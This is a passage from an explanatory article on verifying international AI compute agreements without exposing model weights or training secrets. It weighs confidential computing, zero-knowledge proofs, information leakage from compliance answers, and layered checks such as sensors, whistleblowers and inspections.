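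That 0.44% is the overhead from the log alone. A 2024 benchmark of the H100 by the company Phala Network found that confidential mode itself slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The slowdown occurs mainly because the chip has to encrypt data on its way in and out.

However, the user has to trust the chip maker. Shiina and colleagues assume that the hardware works as advertised and don't account for signals such as timing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically impractical for training frontier models at scale, or for running the largest ones, whose weights take up several terabytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the H100's version as the most relevant one available,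 because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that it needs more research before regulators can rely on it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These risks may be acceptable for commercial secrets, but Harack thinks it could be foolhardy to bet state secrets on current systems withstanding a serious attack by the United States or China. A Chinese agency would also have to trust keys that an American company had put in the chips.

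### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip, because its security comes from mathematics. Let C be a computation that everyone knows, x a public input, y a public output and w the prover's secret, such as a model's weights. The prover shows that it knows some w for which

$$C(x, w) = y$$

and the verifier learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply. A developer that had published a hash of its model could prove that this model, and no other, had produced a certain answer.

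Most such systems still reveal the model's architecture, including the number of layers, because the proof has to follow the structure of the computation. Cankaya mentions one that reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

The main obstacle is cost. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, using a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. At two operations per parameter for each token, the work itself came to

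$$2 \times 1.3 \times 10^{10} \times 2{,}048 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second does this in about 0.43 seconds, so the proof took nearly 1,900 times as long as the work it certified. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have made proofs much more efficient since zkLLM was published in 2024, so real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible within a few years. But in March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) still put the usual proving time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

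Even slow proofs can be useful if the operator proves only a sample of requests. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. If the operator of Cankaya's 200,000-chip fleet set aside 100 chips, or 0.05% of the total, it could prove almost 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, so the same assurance would need 1,000 chips. That estimate extrapolates zkLLM's measurements to models far larger than those tested.

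Anchuri and colleagues describe another method that takes much less computing power than a full proof. The prover commits to every intermediate value in a computation, and the verifier asks to see a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. However, the verifier sees the values it asks for and gets statistical evidence instead of mathematical certainty.

These proofs mostly concern the use of finished models. For training, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of a training run and combine the results into one certificate. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it can leave most of a model unchanged. Another kind of proof shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work it requires doesn't grow with the length of the training run. Two groups at the May workshop discussed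 proofs of the amount of compute used in training, the figure most compute rules depend on.

Even a perfect proof of that figure would cover only the run the developer declared. It could not show that the developer's other chips were idle, so a regulator would still need taps, sensors or inspections to rule out an undeclared run.

Cryptography may also be poorly suited to checking some rules. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that checking can itself expose data. It also cites theoretical limits on quick checks of computations that consult an outside source, which apply even when privacy isn't required. Unlike a limit on FLOP, a rule against helping with biological weapons may need that kind of outside judgement from an expert or another model.

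| Method | What it hides | What it can still reveal | Extra computation | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic hashes and re-computation | All data from the verifier; unsampled data even from the sealed room | Volume and timing of traffic, unless padded | A second run of each sampled item | Parts exist; recording device only simulated |
| Confidential computing | Code, data and weights | Which program ran, chip-hours, power use | Under 7% for most queries on an H100 | On sale, but doubtful against states |
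| Zero-knowledge proofs | Weights and intermediate values | Usually the architecture; the public inputs and outputs | Nearly 1,900 times the work proved, with zkLLM | Research systems, mostly for small models |

### How much a yes or no gives away

Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 clusters, and each one produces a single yes-or-no answer every day. Over a year, the answers can carry at most

$$1{,}000 \times 365 \times 1\ \text{bit} = 365{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

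or about 46 kilobytes. The model in the leaked-record example had roughly 1.6 trillion parameters. Stored at eight bits each, they would take up 12.8 trillion bits, and smuggling them out through these answers would take 35 million years. A strict limit on output is therefore an excellent defence against the theft of a model.

Limiting how much information is released is a much weaker defence for a training schedule. If the daily question is "Did this cluster do any large-scale training today?", 90 yeses in a row, with noes before and after, reveal the exact dates of a 90-day run. There are about 67,000 ways to choose a first and last day within a year, so the dates take only about 16 bits to record. They are a tiny part of the annual total but may be what a competitor wants most.

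Asking a different question helps. If the answer is "Did this cluster keep to the rules today?", an honest operator returns yes whether the chips are training, serving customers or switched off. An answer that everybody expects carries almost no information. If each cluster fails on a fraction q of days, the average information in an answer is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

If one answer in 1,000 reports a failure, each daily yes-or-no answer carries about 0.011 bits on average, so a year of answers from all 1,000 clusters would contain at most about 4,200 bits instead of 365,000. Most of that information would concern faults. Monthly answers would reduce the total further, and could carry at most 12,000 bits a year at any failure rate, but the verifier might then hear about a violation a month late.

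These limits hold only if the devices work as intended. Cankaya notes that a device rigged to leak data could pass on one bit with each deliberate fault, and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to allow before investigating. The parties could also limit how much each question reveals. The working paper describes Agentic Witnessing, a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits, though the answers to many questions would together reveal much more.

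Counting bits gives only the most a rival could learn. A common way to measure what a rival would learn in practice is to compare an analyst's chance of guessing a secret before and after seeing the output. Suppose a training run is equally likely to start in any of 52 weeks, so an analyst with no other information has a 1 in 52 chance of naming the right one. If monthly reports narrow the start to four weeks, the chance rises to 1 in 4. That is a 13-fold increase, or a leak of 3.7 bits. Daily reports would identify the week with certainty and leak 5.7 bits.

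Daley cites research on six narrow tasks that offers a method for measuring and reducing such leakage, but outside data could greatly change the result. In the example, an analyst who knew from delivery records which month the chips would arrive could need only one daily answer to complete the inference.

### Six layers and what they expose

Encryption and sealed rooms are only some of the ways to check an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which drew on 18 expert interviews, sorts the options into six largely independent layers. Its summary describes how each layer works and how ready it is. The table's third column is inferred from the kind of access each layer needs.

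| Layer | How it works | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of the code and data it used | Potentially everything on the chip, if the security fails | Some features exist; not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips or servers, then check it against what the operator declared | Inputs, outputs and parts of the model, if unhashed data escapes | Needs development |
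| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all activity | When and how hard the chips work; re-running work also exposes the model to the checking computers | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Anything the employee knows | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Anything the employee lets slip | Nearly ready |
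| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Anything they can collect | In use for other purposes |

The layers that states could use soonest are also the hardest to filter. A tap can send out only hashes, but no device can stop an engineer from mentioning a new training method in an interview. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends narrow, non-public whistleblower programmes. Intelligence agencies have no such limit, and the monitored state can't check what they collected.

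Very fine sensor readings could expose parts of a model, as the earlier power-trace attacks suggest, but a sensor can also be made deliberately crude. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that coarse readings could be an advantage between rival states because they contain fewer commercial secrets. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues this work with measurements from an H200, including cases where training was hidden among declared work for customers.

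*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, confirming that it was allowed, ruling out undeclared work on known clusters, and ruling out unknown clusters. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest check, so even a flawless zero-knowledge proof for the first task would achieve little if nobody was looking for hidden data centres. Finding those depends on tracing chips from factory to scrapyard, as with location checks, or on people and satellites. It also requires a register of who owns which chips, and a sealed room can't substitute for that register.

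*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers such a register less sensitive than records of use, because it contains no weights or algorithms. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but the paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. A commercial competitor would learn less from the register than from a description of a training run, but could still see how fast a company was expanding.

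### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that nobody has tested these systems against a determined state. Cankaya agrees, calls the paper's account of possible attacks under-developed, and asks security experts to find mistakes. The paper's main reply is that a state that cheats while staying in a treaty must avoid detection every time. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will detect it, which may be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could practise on a private copy of the system first.

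The threat of exposure reassures the verifier more than the prover, because a prover can't recover a leaked model, while a verifier that misses one violation can still catch the next. If a government thought a rival's model weights were worth more than the treaty, the threat would not deter it. This is another reason to keep weights out of the check wherever the rule being verified allows it.

A second concern is hidden flaws in the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review of chip manufacturing which concludes that no single technique can rule out deliberate sabotage by a highly capable adversary. Their design therefore compares the output of different machines, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. This works only if the machines are truly different, and three clusters with separate suppliers would be difficult to assemble because TSMC makes most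 advanced AI chips. The small devices that make the final comparisons could use older, simpler chips from domestic factories, which is one reason the design assigns them the critical work.

Harack prefers a secure neutral data centre that both sides oversee. One shared site would be easier to guard than a room in every data centre, and both governments could concentrate their best security staff there. But the prover would have to send its data off-site, and a successful attack could expose the secrets of every cluster that used the site. Cankaya's arrangement keeps each prover's data on its own premises, but it requires many more rooms where security could fail. The working paper leaves open which of the two a government would accept.

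False alarms could undo much of the protection. If 0.01% of honest checks failed because of a software bug or memory error, 11,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a day. To show that it had complied, the prover might have to give investigators some of the data the system was supposed to hide. Cankaya wants long trials to identify the usual faults, and an agreed series of investigative steps, each revealing slightly more than the last. Without these measures, a verifier could use every fault as an excuse to see more.

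Cryptographic methods can't control what rivals learn from other sources. According to Daley, a good protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but governments still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Designers can make reports less frequent, later and less detailed, and the monitored state can pad its traffic or keep chips busy with unimportant work. These measures cost money or slow detection, and they don't prevent satellites from photographing the cooling plant.

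There is also disagreement about how much a system needs to record. In a working paper, Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of chips serving customers, are too coarse to catch a determined cheat and would be little help in enforcing a list of approved models or forbidden uses. Cankaya therefore calls for evidence that can identify every pass through a model. Enforcing those lists probably does require that much detail. An agreement that only requires governments to declare their largest training runs could begin with chip counts and coarse power readings. These would miss small violations, but they would not require access to model weights, code or customers' conversations.
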